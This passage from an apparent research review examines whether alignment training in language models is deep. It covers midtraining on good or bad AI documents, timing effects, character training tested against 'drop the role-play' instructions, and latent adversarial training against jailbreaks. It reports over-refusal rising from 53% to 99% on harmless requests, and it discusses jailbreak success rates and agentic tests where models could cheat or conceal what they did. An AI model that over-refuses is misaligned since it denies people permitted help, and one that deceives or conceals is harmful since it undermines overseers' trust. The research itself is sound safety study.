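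This is the opposite of what Jagadeesh and colleagues found when they fine-tuned on bad medical advice. Reinforcement learning may entrench good conduct in a way that training on text about it doesn't. But the studies differ in model size, fine-tuning method and tests, and the OpenAI comparison has the flaw already described. They don't establish whether any kind of alignment training makes this particular attack harder.

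### The same text in a larger model

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, tests the same documents on a model about the size of o4-mini. In midtraining, a stage between pretraining and post-training, one copy of the model trained on 230,000 documents about well-behaved AI and another on 230,000 about badly behaved AI. A third copy skipped midtraining. All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on mathematics, coding and reasoning, without safety training, which could have masked a difference between them.

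The result depended on how closely the test resembled the documents. On the two-option questions, the model trained on good documents did best and the model trained on bad documents did worst, as expected. On conversational tests of deception, harmful advice and similar conduct, these two models scored about the same on all but two, and each did at least as well as the model trained on neither. On one of those two, the model trained on bad documents did better. On agentic tests, in which a model works through a task and has chances to cheat or conceal what it did, the three models' average scores did not differ significantly.

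Saturation may partly explain the smaller differences on the two-option questions. All three models chose the aligned action much more often than the smaller models had, and these questions are easy for stronger models. When Tice and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to answer as a harmless assistant, it chose the misaligned action less than 1% of the time. Saturation is a less convincing explanation for the conversational tests, where both sets of documents appeared to help.

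That pattern suggests that the documents' subject mattered more than whether the AI in them behaved well. OpenAI hypothesizes that training on documents about alignment failures, whether the AI gives in or resists, makes such failures more salient to the model, so that later training can discourage them more efficiently. If so, researchers who compared a model trained on good documents only with a model trained on neither kind would credit the good examples with an effect that bad ones could also produce. This result is a reason for studies of depth to include a copy trained on the opposite content, which few do.

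Scores on every conversational test except one about blackmail also improved as reinforcement learning went on, although the rewards concerned only mathematics, code and reasoning. This shows that ordinary reinforcement learning can change alignment scores without any reward for good character, which makes the comparison missing from the study by Jagadeesh and colleagues more important.

### Content or timing?

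People who argue for early alignment training often assume that what a model learns first is hardest to remove. Another possibility is that a disposition persists as long as later training doesn't oppose it, no matter when the model learned it. Developers should start alignment in pretraining if timing matters, but if content matters instead, they could start later, provided that the examples cover the right situations and later training doesn't contradict them.

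Tice and colleagues varied when models read the good documents. Some models read them throughout pretraining and midtraining, and others only during a final stretch of continued pretraining, with about a tenth as much synthetic text. After post-training, the early version chose misaligned actions 13.2% of the time and the late version 15.2%. They trained only one model per condition, so the two-point gap could be chance. Before post-training, the late documents had changed the models' behavior more than the early ones. Bad documents had similar effects, except that some of the late versions caused a rise in misalignment that lasted through post-training, while bad documents spread throughout training did not.

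None of this suggests that training a trait early installs it deeply. The safety data in post-training also help explain why the effect of the good documents lasted. Those data mostly covered misuse, such as toxic language and dangerous requests, while the documents concerned deception and the pursuit of power. Post-training included little about the situations on the test, so it neither reinforced nor weakened the earlier lesson. Tice and colleagues point to this mismatch to explain why misalignment rose slightly after post-training in the model trained on good documents.

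Surviving ordinary post-training may be a weak test of whether timing matters, and the effects of early training might still be harder to undo under attack. The emergent-misalignment experiment doesn't support this, since models that read good documents from the start gained no protection, but it didn't include models that read them late. A direct test would train copies of one model on the same documents at different points in training, train matched copies on the opposite documents, and then apply the same harmful fine-tuning to all of them. If timing itself matters, the early copies should change more slowly than the late ones, whichever documents they read.

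### Character training and breaking character

The experiments described so far inferred depth from tests built to measure something else. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) instead start with a hypothesis about depth. They compare shallow traits to an actor's performance on stage and deep ones to the actor's behaviour offstage. Under this hypothesis, a deeply installed trait should replace the model's idea of how the assistant behaves when it isn't playing a part.

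One study trained three small open chat models to adopt eleven characters, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and one that hides malice in helpful-sounding advice. Each character starts from about ten handwritten first-person statements. In the first stage, called distillation, a larger model answers questions in that character, and direct preference optimization trains the small model to prefer those answers to its own. The small model is then trained on 10,000 reflections it has written about its own character and 2,000 conversations it has had with a copy of itself.

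In the main test, each model received 500 ordinary prompts with an added instruction to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. The instruction had eight versions. A separate classifier then guessed which of the eleven characters had written each answer. If it could still identify the character, the instruction had not removed it.

Characters created by a system prompt often reverted to the usual helpful assistant. Those created by steering held up much better in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. Fine-tuning gave the best results on average, and the full method did better than distillation alone.

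However, the poor results of system prompts are weak evidence of how deeply training installed the character. A prompt that assigns a character and an instruction to abandon it are both text, and a model that follows instructions well should obey the later one. The trained models had no assigned role to give up, so for them "be your real self" may be an instruction to stay in character. The test therefore shows that training changed the default character, as hypothesized, but it doesn't measure how much effort it would take to change it back.

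The comparison with steering is more informative. Steering doesn't change the weights, but its effect largely persisted despite the instruction in two of the three models, presumably because the vector was still acting on every token while the model read and answered. A trait can therefore pass this test even if it is easy to reverse.

A second test placed an answer from the original model in the conversation and asked the trained model to continue. The table shows the classifier's F1 score, a measure of accuracy where 1 is perfect, and how often a judge model found the fully trained model's answers more coherent than those from the other methods.

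| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Character recognised after distillation alone | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
| Character recognised after full training | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| More coherent than system prompts | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| More coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |

Full training made the characters considerably more persistent in all three models. It also involved more training text, so the gain could come from the quantity of text and not from anything special about self-reflection. Maiya and colleagues suggest testing this by varying the amount and source of that text. The coherence results matter for the comparison with steering because a classifier can easily recognise an exaggerated answer. One steered reply in a sarcastic character broke down into capital letters and a chain of hyphenated insults, which would still count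 as the character persisting.

Averaging over eleven characters also hides any asymmetry between them. These models began as polite assistants, so the loving character extends what their developers had trained and the malicious one opposes it. If the developers' safety training goes deep, the malicious character should break more easily than the loving one under the same instruction, and the sarcastic one should fall somewhere between. Checking this requires only separate scores for each character, since the models and prompts already exist.

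### Learning to disagree

More training does not always make a trait more persistent. Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, made a chat model highly resistant to jailbreaks using 66 short statements from personality questionnaires, none of which mentions harmful requests. Their method, a form of latent adversarial training, in effect trains the model to resist steering. At each step, an automated search finds a small change to the model's activations that pushes it toward the wrong answer, and training then teaches the model to give the right answer anyway.

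In Qwen3-8B, attack success fell to nearly zero for direct requests and five kinds of jailbreak after 30 training steps, which took minutes on one processor. Ordinary latent adversarial training on harmful requests used 75 times as many examples. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to how well a disposition will withstand prompts. The behaviour being trained seems to matter more, as it did when Qi and colleagues extended refusals with only 256 examples. These tests don't show whether the new resistance would survive fine-tuning.

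By default, the method uses only statements of bad traits, such as "I insult people", and trains the model to reply that it does not agree. A variant uses statements of good traits, such as "I love to help others", and trains the model to agree. Comparing the two does not necessarily show whether removing bad traits works better than inducing good ones.

But the two versions also practise different replies. In the disagreement version, the model practises something close to refusal while the search pushes it toward saying yes, as a jailbreak does. In the agreement version, it practises saying yes while the search pushes it toward no. An advantage for disagreement could therefore come mostly from practice at refusing rather than from the trait. The model's refusal rate on harmless requests that sound dangerous rose from 53% to 66% (0.5 in log-odds), which gives some reason to suspect this.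 The increase was still much smaller than under ordinary latent adversarial training, which raised the rate to 99% at a similar level of safety.

Rewording the statements would distinguish between the two explanations. Agreeing with "I avoid insulting people" expresses the same disposition as disagreeing with "I insult people". If both wordings protected the model equally, the protection would come from the trait. If only the wording that calls for disagreement protected it, the 66 statements would have taught the model mainly to say no under pressure.
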